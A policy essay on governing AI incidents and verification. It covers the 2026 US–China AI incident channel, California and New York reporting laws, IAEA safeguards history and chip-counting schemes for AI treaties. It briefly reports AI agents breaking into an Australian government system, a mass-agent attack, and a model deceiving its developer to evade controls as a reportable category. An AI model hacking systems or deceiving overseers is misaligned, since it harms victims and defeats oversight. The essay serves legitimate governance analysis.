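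Communication links of this kind have a poor record between the United States and China. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese military did not answer an American call on their hotline. Fortune (2023) attributes the silence to politics, since the equipment worked. China's leaders decide through slow consultation and do not want rival generals talking to each other in real time. They also suspect that Americans use hotlines to avoid the consequences of a provocation.

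### The agreement of September 2026

The American proposal for an AI channel followed the disclosures about AI agents that summer. Channel 4 News' *Comparing 2026 AI race to 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis* (2026) recounts that OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government system in June, but the company did not discover this until August and informed Australia in September. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, asked Channel 4 what would happen if an American agent hacked a Chinese website next. Each government would need a way to convince the other that nobody had ordered the attack.

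US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the idea of an AI hotline with Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York the weekend before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* reports that the hotline might cover warnings about rogue AI anywhere in the world and about actions by a country's own AI that could look like an attack.

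The published result is three sentences long. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the American and Chinese versions. Both describe a dialogue on "risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November, and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American text uses Trump's term for the technology, "super intelligence", which the White House said both leaders had agreed on, but the Chinese text uses "AI". The two governments also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to CBS News.

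The White House did not say what would count as an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). It was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, welcomed the dialogue but warned against letting it "drift toward global governance".

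Christopher LaRoche, one of the two scholars who doubted that AI governance should start with treaties, wrote about the channel in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on 15 November. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes LaRoche as calling the channel "a step in the right direction". LaRoche wrote that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it was unclear how either government would assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack. This problem is closer to the one the hotline addressed than to the one after Chernobyl. An AI agent that breaks into a power grid does much the same things as a military hacker, whereas nobody in Sweden thought that the radiation was a weapon.

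The agreement still shows that some cooperation is possible while one side is ahead. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more leeway to approve talks. A warning channel does not reduce that lead, so the United States could accept one without waiting for parity. Chan thought an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

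### The Shenzhen meeting

In a speech on 10 November, before Trump and Xi met again, Bessent expanded the agenda. He said the talks would cover how to test advanced models before release and how to keep people in command of them. He also wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert.

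Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for better coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper. Trump said that they both favoured at least minimal safeguards. When asked what these would be, he said they had not discussed definitions, as iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* reports. The next day he announced that he and Xi would develop "joint guardrails", but gave no details of their content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). This was a change from September, when Trump had said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

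Bessent described the most specific outcome, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This agreement would go further than the 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But no written statement from the talks included it, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported the following week.

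Two months earlier, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai had said that without a shared definition of "meaningful human control", each country could use the phrase to justify a different amount of autonomy. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes the proposals that Jiang and Melanie Sisson of Brookings made through a long-running dialogue between American and Chinese experts. Sisson wanted only humans to be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. Jiang proposed a dedicated military hotline, while warning that exchanges between automated systems could escalate too fast for people to intervene.

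The two militaries have continued to talk separately. Their working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). But by early December, neither government appeared to have publicly defined an AI incident or named the people at each end of the channel. Staffing had caused trouble before, when the two countries met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. The Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, which Brookings calls a mismatch.

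### Whether anyone would believe a warning

A country that had deliberately hacked another would also want to call it an accident. Suppose the victim thinks there is a probability $p$ that an intrusion was deliberate. A deliberate attacker would send a message claiming an accident with probability $a$, and a country whose AI really had escaped would send one with probability $h$. After the message arrives, the victim should put the chance of a deliberate attack at

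$$\frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)h}.$$

If attackers and countries with real accidents are equally likely to claim an accident, the claim should not change a victim's initial estimate of a 50 percent chance that the intrusion was deliberate. A warning sent before the victim notices the intrusion is more informative, because an attacker has little reason to reveal it. If attackers would send such a warning 5 percent of the time and countries with real accidents 50 percent of the time, receiving one lowers the chance of a deliberate attack from 50 percent to about 9 percent.

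A warning could also include evidence, such as the AI agent's logs, or a way to shut the agent down. But these might reveal how a company's models work or how the agent got through the victim's defences. Radiation data revealed much less. Governments could make sharing this information easier by agreeing in advance on what a report must contain, as they did in the 1986 convention.

An early warning also requires someone to notice the incident. Sweden detected Chernobyl's fallout two days after the explosion, without Soviet help. Australia learned about the June intrusion from OpenAI about three months later, and OpenAI had not known about it for most of that time. Foreign detection made secrecy futile in 1986 and gave the Soviet government a reason to accept a duty to report. AI companies and their governments face less of this pressure, because some incidents will remain unknown unless the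 developer looks for them.

### Reporting duties in California and New York

US officials can warn China only about AI incidents the government knows of. California and New York have passed laws requiring AI developers to report some of these incidents. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

California defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require actual harm: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophe of a kind the law describes. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York's definitions largely follow California's.

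| | 1986 convention | California | New York | US–China channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The country responsible for the site | Frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Either government |
| What triggers a report | A release that may cross a border and affect safety | Mostly actual injury or catastrophe | Much the same as California | "Incidents", undefined |
| Deadline | "Forthwith" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | None published |
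| Who receives it | Countries that may be affected, and the IAEA | A state emergency office, or the relevant authorities if lives are in danger | A state office | The other government |
| Penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million for a first violation | None published |

The state laws set deadlines and fines, which the convention does not, but their triggers are narrower. The convention applies when a release might affect another country, whereas a California developer whose agent broke into a foreign ministry without hurting anyone might not have to report it. None of the 2026 break-ins is known to have injured anybody, so they would probably count only if they met the deception test. Lawmakers could fix this by adding serious unauthorised access to outside systems to the list of reportable incidents. Developers would object that they might have to report many trivial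 cases, as power stations would if every small leak counted. The convention avoids this problem by covering only releases that could matter to another country's safety.

The deadlines would also be slow for an international emergency. California normally gives the developer 15 days to report. Both laws count from when the developer learns of the incident, so they would not have shortened the two months before OpenAI discovered the Australian intrusion. The reports go to state officials, and neither law requires anyone to tell a foreign government. California may pass the reports to the federal government, which could then use the channel to Beijing, but only the developer's report to the state is legally required.

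## Nuclear inspection after Iraq, and counting AI chips

The 1986 conventions rely on governments to report their own accidents. Safeguards, the IAEA's system of accounting, monitoring and inspection, check what governments report. Until 1991 inspectors mainly checked that the nuclear material a country had declared was still there. That year they learned that Iraq had been running a large secret programme alongside its declared one. Several plans for AI would have inspectors count chips much as the IAEA counts plutonium, so they could have the same strengths as nuclear accounting and the same weakness of missing what a country doesn't declare.

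### How the accounts work

A country under full safeguards keeps books on all its nuclear material, and the IAEA audits them. At a plant that separates plutonium from spent fuel, the work goes roughly like this:

1. The operator declares the plant's design and lists its material, giving the type, quantity, form and location of each item.
2. The operator measures what comes in and goes out. Inspectors repeat some of these measurements by weighing containers, reading their radiation and sending samples to a laboratory.
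3. Inspectors seal containers and install cameras, so that they need not measure everything again on the next visit. A broken seal does not prove theft, but it means measuring again.
4. On each visit, inspectors compare the operator's records with the country's reports and check a random selection of items. Routine visits cover agreed points in the plant, not every room.
5. About once a year, the operator takes a full inventory and the agency draws up a balance.

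The balance is a subtraction:

$$\text{MUF} = (\text{opening stock} + \text{receipts}) - (\text{shipments} + \text{closing stock}).$$

"Material unaccounted for" (MUF) is almost never zero in a plant that dissolves fuel in acid and pumps it through kilometres of pipe, because every measurement has an error and some plutonium sticks to the equipment. Inspectors have to decide whether the MUF is larger than these effects can explain.

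According to von Knebel's *Case Study*, which reviews nuclear safeguards for lessons on AI standards, the IAEA spent 39 percent of its 2020 budget on safeguards. That was more than it spent on nuclear energy, nuclear safety and technical cooperation together.

### Significant quantities and detection times

The IAEA uses the "significant quantity" to judge how large a loss of nuclear material matters. This is the approximate amount from which somebody might be able to make a bomb. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* gives the current values as 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. For uranium below 20 percent enrichment, which a bomb maker would have to enrich further, the value is 75 kilograms of uranium-235. These amounts allow for losses during manufacture, which is why the plutonium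 figure is higher than the 6 kilograms in the Nagasaki bomb. Critics have long called that figure too high, since a skilled designer needs less.

Inspectors also have to detect missing material early enough for governments to respond. The IAEA estimates that a country could turn plutonium metal into bomb components in 7 to 10 days, while plutonium still inside spent fuel would take one to three months. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that such figures cautiously assume the country has already built the secret workshops it needs, practised on substitute materials and assembled the rest of the bomb. Inspectors should then detect a loss in roughly the time it takes to convert the material. But the agency's goal is to detect a loss of separated plutonium within a month, so a country could finish the components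 about three weeks before inspectors notice.

### An error of eighty kilograms

If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and its combined measurements are uncertain by 1 percent, its annual balance is uncertain by 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities.

If inspectors investigated every gap above 8 kilograms, they would raise false alarms nearly every other year. To keep false alarms to 5 percent, they would have to ignore gaps below about 132 kilograms, which is 1.645 times the error. A real loss of 8 kilograms would then raise the chance of an alarm only from 5 percent to about 6. Inspectors would have a 95 percent chance of detecting a loss only if it reached about 263 kilograms, enough for more than thirty bombs.

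Japan's Rokkasho plant, whose owner has repeatedly postponed its opening, is designed to separate about that much. Greenpeace warned in *New Japanese plutonium plant to increase proliferation risk* (2002) that inspectors there would be unable to detect the loss of "tens of kilograms" a year. If inspectors relied on an annual balance with a 1 percent error, that warning would understate the loss they could miss. Such gaps can build up over the years. Dawn reported in January 2003 that an older, smaller Japanese plant at Tokaimura had extracted 6,890 kilograms of plutonium since 1977, 206 kilograms less than originally estimated. An official blamed mostly poor measurement and miscalculation, and nobody has shown that any of the 206 kilograms went into a weapon.

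Inspectors compensate partly by balancing the books more often. In one month the same plant handles about 667 kilograms, so a 1 percent error is under 7 kilograms, and the chance of noticing a sudden loss of 8 kilograms rises to about one in three. But if each monthly test has a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 46 percent. More frequent balances also don't correct an instrument that errs slightly in the same direction every month.

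For this reason the agency adds checks that do not depend on weighing. At a large plant, inspectors verify the pipework during construction, before radiation makes it inaccessible. Sensors track the level and density of liquid in the tanks, cameras watch the exits, and an on-site laboratory analyses samples quickly. A thief would have to get past all of these at once, so the plant is much better protected than its annual balance suggests. The added protection is hard to quantify, and some critics are not satisfied. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* concludes that governments should forbid such plants unless they have highly credible assurance that inspectors would detect every significant diversion. The Acheson–Lilienthal consultants reached much the same view in 1946.

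### What inspectors missed in Iraq

This accounting starts from what a country declares. Iraq joined the NPT in 1969, and inspectors visited its research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year, mainly to check the highly enriched uranium in research reactor fuel. In November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, they found all of it in place.

After Iraq's defeat, the UN Security Council ordered the country in April 1991 to give up any nuclear weapons work, and gave the IAEA the right to look wherever it wanted. Iraq replied that it had no such work. Then a defector told American officials about calutrons, machines that use giant magnets to separate uranium isotopes. The Manhattan Project had used them at Oak Ridge, but the United States abandoned them after the war as inefficient, and few people in the 1980s expected a country to choose them.

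On 28 June inspectors arrived at a military site near Fallujah as Iraqi trucks were driving away with calutron parts. Soldiers fired over their heads, but the inspectors photographed the trucks, and nine days later Iraq admitted to an enrichment programme. In September another team found papers on bomb design in Baghdad and refused to give them back. Iraq held the team in a car park for four days before letting it leave with the papers.

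The secret programme had employed thousands of people, some of them in buildings at Tuwaitha close to the ones inspectors visited. It had made only small amounts of enriched uranium, none of it bomb grade. But in August 1990 Iraq had started a rushed project to make a bomb from safeguarded reactor fuel, and only the war interrupted it. Because inspectors visited months apart, they might have discovered too late that the fuel was missing.

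Iraq had broken its promise to declare all its nuclear material, so Von Knebel goes too far in writing that, by the standards of 1990, it was in theory "100% compliant". Only the part of the programme that Iraq chose to show had passed every test. The agency already had the legal power to ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but it had never used that power at an undeclared site and had little information about where to look.

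### The Additional Protocol

Some changes did not need a new treaty. The IAEA's Board confirmed in 1992 that inspectors could ask to see undeclared sites, and it began to accept intelligence from member governments. The agency tried to use its special inspection power in North Korea in February 1993, after its samples had contradicted the country's account of its plutonium, but North Korea refused.

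Wider access required each country's consent. In May 1997 the Board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a text that a country can add to its existing agreement. A country that accepts it has to report much more than its nuclear material, including:

- its uranium mines
- research on making nuclear fuel, even where it involves no nuclear material
- factories that make parts such as centrifuge rotors
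- every building on a nuclear site
- exports of specialised equipment

Inspectors can follow up with visits at 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for another building on a site where they are already working. They can wipe surfaces with cotton cloth and have a laboratory check it for microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium. These particles can show that a plant has enriched uranium beyond its declared level, even after a thorough cleaning. A country may shield trade secrets during a visit, as long as inspectors can still answer the question that brought them.

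The agency's goal changed along with its powers. It now checks whether a country's declaration is complete as well as correct. To judge this, analysts compare what the country reports, what inspectors find, and information from other sources. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes one tool for gathering this outside information, a database that collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day. Software tags each item by country and facility, and an analyst responsible for that country confirms or discards it.

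The protocol is voluntary, and proving that a whole country hides nothing is much harder than accounting for the material at one plant. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that 182 states had full safeguards agreements that year, and 137 of those also had the protocol. The IAEA was confident that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in only 75 of the 137. For another 61, it was confident only about the material they had declared.

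Outsiders have also continued to find important sites before inspectors do, so the new inspection methods seem more useful for checking suspected violations than for discovering them. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts that an Iranian opposition group exposed the country's secret nuclear work in 2002, and the IAEA confirmed violations afterwards. Defectors revealed the Soviet Union's illegal biological weapons. The treaty banning those weapons has no inspectors, so none were looking for them.

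### How many chips a training run needs

Counting chips would let inspectors estimate how large a model somebody could train. The number needed is

$$N = \frac{C}{s \times u \times t},$$

where $C$ is the total number of operations, $s$ the top speed of one chip, $u$ its utilisation (the share of that speed it achieves in practice) and $t$ the time in seconds. Belfield's agency would pay closest attention to runs above about $10^{26}$ operations. With chips that do $10^{15}$ operations a second, 40 percent utilisation and 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, such a run takes about 32,000 chips.

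That speed is close to the maximum for Nvidia's H100, released in 2022. The company's B200, which data centres began installing in large numbers in 2025, does about $2.25 \times 10^{15}$ operations a second in the same 16-bit arithmetic. Training runs have grown too. Developers rarely publish their size, but Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations to train Grok 4 in 2025, so $10^{27}$ is a cautious guess for a frontier run in 2026.

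| Operations in the run | Chip | Chips needed for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{26}$ | H100 | 32,000 |
| $10^{26}$ | B200 | 14,000 |
| $10^{27}$ | B200 | 143,000 |

At roughly 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the last of these would draw nearly 300 megawatts, as much as a couple of hundred thousand American homes. But the number of chips needed depends on the precision of the arithmetic. A B200 works twice as fast in 8-bit numbers, which some developers use for much of their training, so the run would need half as many chips, and a treaty would have to specify which operations it counts.

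The formula also gives an AI equivalent of conversion time. A data centre with 143,000 B200s could complete a run of $10^{26}$ operations in nine days, about as long as the IAEA estimates it takes to turn plutonium metal into bomb parts. Monthly inspections would be too infrequent to stop such a run.

Chips are easier to count than plutonium in a pipe. They have serial numbers, so a perfect inventory is at least possible. It is much harder to establish what a chip has computed. Suppose inspectors compare the operations a data centre's chips could have done in a year with those its owner declared. At 40 percent utilisation, the 143,000 chips do about $4 \times 10^{27}$ operations. If inspectors cannot tell whether utilisation was 40 or 45 percent, they could miss $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations, enough for five runs at Belfield's threshold. This is the same problem as the 80 missing kilograms,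 and here too inspectors would need evidence beyond the accounts.

### Chips as the counterpart of uranium

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry and colleagues give four reasons to focus on compute. Large clusters of chips are detectable, governments can count chips and restrict who gets them, and very few companies can make them. Data and algorithms have none of these properties to the same degree. Among other measures, the paper discusses an international register that would track advanced chips from the factory onwards. It also warns that such controls could invade privacy and concentrate power in whoever runs them, and recommends leaving ordinary computers alone. Belfield and O'Keefe, who each proposed a design for an AI agency, were among the co-authors, so the paper's proposals and theirs are less independent than they look.

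Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) reviews how verification worked in three kinds of nuclear agreement and concludes that checking AI development on thousands of specialised chips need not be harder than problems nuclear inspectors have already handled. This depends on engineers developing affordable ways to check what chips are doing without exposing secrets, and on governments setting up an early, incomplete system with enough legal authority that they can close its gaps quickly once they want to.

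Iraq is good evidence for that second preparation. In 1991 the IAEA already had inspectors, laboratories and agreements with most countries, so it could build on them when governments became alarmed. But its Board took six years to approve the protocol, and 45 of the 182 countries had not brought it into force by 2024. There may not be that much time to fix an inspection system for AI.

A paper by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit, *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), describes how inspectors could check the chips themselves. Software on each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory, and the developer would keep a detailed log of every large training run. Inspectors would pick chips at random and test whether their fingerprints match the log by repeating short stretches of the declared training. The chance of catching an undeclared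 run follows the same formula as the chance of catching secret nuclear tests. If a tenth of the chips carried a fingerprint from the undeclared run, a random sample of 30 chips would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one of them, whether the data centre held ten thousand chips or a million. The scheme assumes that inspectors know where all the chips are, so it also needs a register of them.

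Baker and several colleagues took up the subject again in 2025 and described six layers of verification. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. As with the cameras and tank sensors in a plutonium plant, a cheat would have to defeat several layers. Much of the equipment did not yet exist or had not been seriously tested.

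Krawec examined 24 of the IAEA's tools and looked for an AI counterpart to each. The closest match to nuclear accounting is a confidential inventory of all the hardware in a data centre, including memory and cooling. Krawec rates its feasibility low because it needs an international body with the power to demand it. Voluntary reports by developers rate in the middle. A public database of news, patents and chip shipments rates highest, since researchers could build it without anyone's permission. This ranking by how soon work could start is almost the reverse of a ranking by how much each tool would prove, because a country with something to hide could easily accept a database of published news.

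### What American and Chinese experts have proposed

In September 2026, news coverage described proposals by Melanie Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang for an AI hotline and human control of cyberattacks as "nuclear-style safeguards". The phrase is misleading if it suggests safeguards like the IAEA's. The original publication, Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, is about acceptable uses of AI in national security. Jiang's red lines, as The Straits Times reports them, would stop AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems, and would protect energy, finance and health care. These are rules of conduct, and the newspaper's account of them includes no counting of chips or inspection of data centres.

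Neither government has endorsed the proposals. China has an obvious office to negotiate them, since its Foreign Ministry's arms control department handles AI together with nuclear weapons and missiles. In the United States, the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon share responsibility for AI. China objects to any use of AI safety as a pretext for technological barriers, and it could well see a chip register as such a pretext if the countries restricting its chip imports ran it.

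Twelve Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) on 24 November, five days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The paper first draws on past cooperation to explore how far the two countries could work together on verification, then examines how to turn a broad goal into a claim that somebody can check. "This data centre ran no training above $10^{26}$ operations in October" would be checkable, unlike "we train safely". The paper discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. Plausible examples would be an auditor's visit, a cryptographic record of a computation and a monitor wired into a data centre. The researchers do not present any of this as ready for use, and they want the two countries to develop methods that both can trust.

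Joint development is meant to let the inspector trust the instrument's readings and the host trust that it reveals nothing more than agreed. The conflict between these needs also troubled American and Soviet missile inspectors. Neither government is likely to accept a sealed device that the other built alone.

Until verification technology works, the easiest rule to check would be a total shutdown of data centres. David (in Somerville), a blogger who disclaims expertise, writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean such a shutdown, with inspectors and satellites to confirm it. Better tools would let the data centres turn back on for permitted work. That seems right. Governments could check a shutdown now, much as they could count missile silos from space in 1972, but it would cost so much that they are unlikely to agree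 to it. The main benefit of verification technology would be to lower the cost of keeping a treaty by allowing permitted work to continue.

Governments would also have to decide how much doubt to accept. War on the Rocks points out that when Kennedy's negotiators asked for seven inspections a year and Khrushchev offered three, both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to tolerate, not seismologists' estimates. The IAEA's 8-kilogram threshold and one-month goal are judgements of the same kind, as any threshold for chips would be.

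### What a chip count would miss

Ian Stewart, a non-proliferation specialist, rejected the IAEA as a model for AI soon after OpenAI proposed it. In *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, Stewart (2023) accepts that safeguards work for nuclear material. But he argues that nobody had yet established a credible path by which AI could destroy the world, whereas everybody understands how a nuclear bomb destroys a city. He concludes from the nuclear case that states act together only once they agree that a threat is real and what it is.

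The history supports Stewart on the strongest inspection powers, which governments granted only after Iraq frightened them. It gives less support for waiting until everybody agrees. Inspection started small around 1960 as a condition of nuclear trade, long before most countries accepted that their own programmes needed watching. The AI break-ins of 2026 have made one path to serious harm, through hacking, much easier to describe, though they are far from showing a path to the end of the world. A modest register of chips might not need the consensus Stewart asks for, but putting inspectors inside American and Chinese data centres probably would.

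Copying is a more technical difficulty, because a chip count can show that somebody has the means to train a frontier model, but not that somebody has obtained the finished weights. The usual reply is that running a model takes chips too. A model with 500 billion weights needs about $10^{12}$ operations for each fragment of text, so a chip like the H100, at 40 percent utilisation, can produce about 400 fragments a second. If an AI agent works at 50 fragments a second, one chip supports eight agents, and the 32,000 chips of the earlier example support about 256,000.

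Chips limit how many copies anyone can run, which matters if the danger comes from an enormous workforce of AI agents. The limit helps much less against smaller groups of agents. On the same assumptions, the roughly 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face attack would have needed about 150 chips, far too few to show up in any register aimed at frontier training. Counting chips has to be combined with guarding the weights, and it is most useful before training has finished.

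The amount of compute worth watching also keeps shrinking. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months. At that rate, a capability that takes 32,000 chips today would take 4,000 of the same chips in two years and 500 in four. Newer chips would cut the number further. The IAEA, by contrast, has used the same significant quantities since the 1970s.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which argues for a worldwide means of pausing AI training, proposes that an expert panel keep revising the compute threshold. The panel would give each new model a broad set of tests. Whenever a model reached a known level of ability with less compute than before, the limit would come down to match. The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission update its own compute threshold without a new law. Regular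 revision would keep the threshold up to date, but each cut would bring more owners and smaller buildings under inspection. The paper also concedes that tests cannot reveal unknown dangers and that the limit would need a large safety margin. A compute threshold therefore looks more like a way to gain some years than a permanent rule.

Finally, chips leave no equivalent of the particles that nuclear inspectors collect on cotton cloths. Data centres give off heat, draw electricity and can be seen by satellite during construction, but from outside, one that trains a frontier model looks like one that stores videos. Supporters of compute governance reply that inspectors could start at the factories. If they know how many advanced chips the few manufacturers have made, and can find almost all of them, the number missing limits how much training could be done in secret. But if inspectors lost track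 of just 1 percent of 20 million registered chips as fast as the H100, the missing 200,000 would be enough for six training runs of $10^{26}$ operations at once. The register would also have to include chips that China makes for itself, which won't appear in foreign customs records.

The lack of radiation from AI chips may be less of an obstacle to discovering a secret project than to proving it exists. In Iraq in 1991 and Iran in 2002, the decisive early information came from people, and physical evidence then made it hard to deny. An AI inspector who received a similar tip would need access to the chips and their logs to confirm it, so a right to visit undeclared sites at short notice would be at least as important as it is in the Additional Protocol. Tips would also come more readily from California, where an engineer who reported a hidden training run might lose a job and need a lawyer,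 than from China, where an engineer who reported a state project could face prison.
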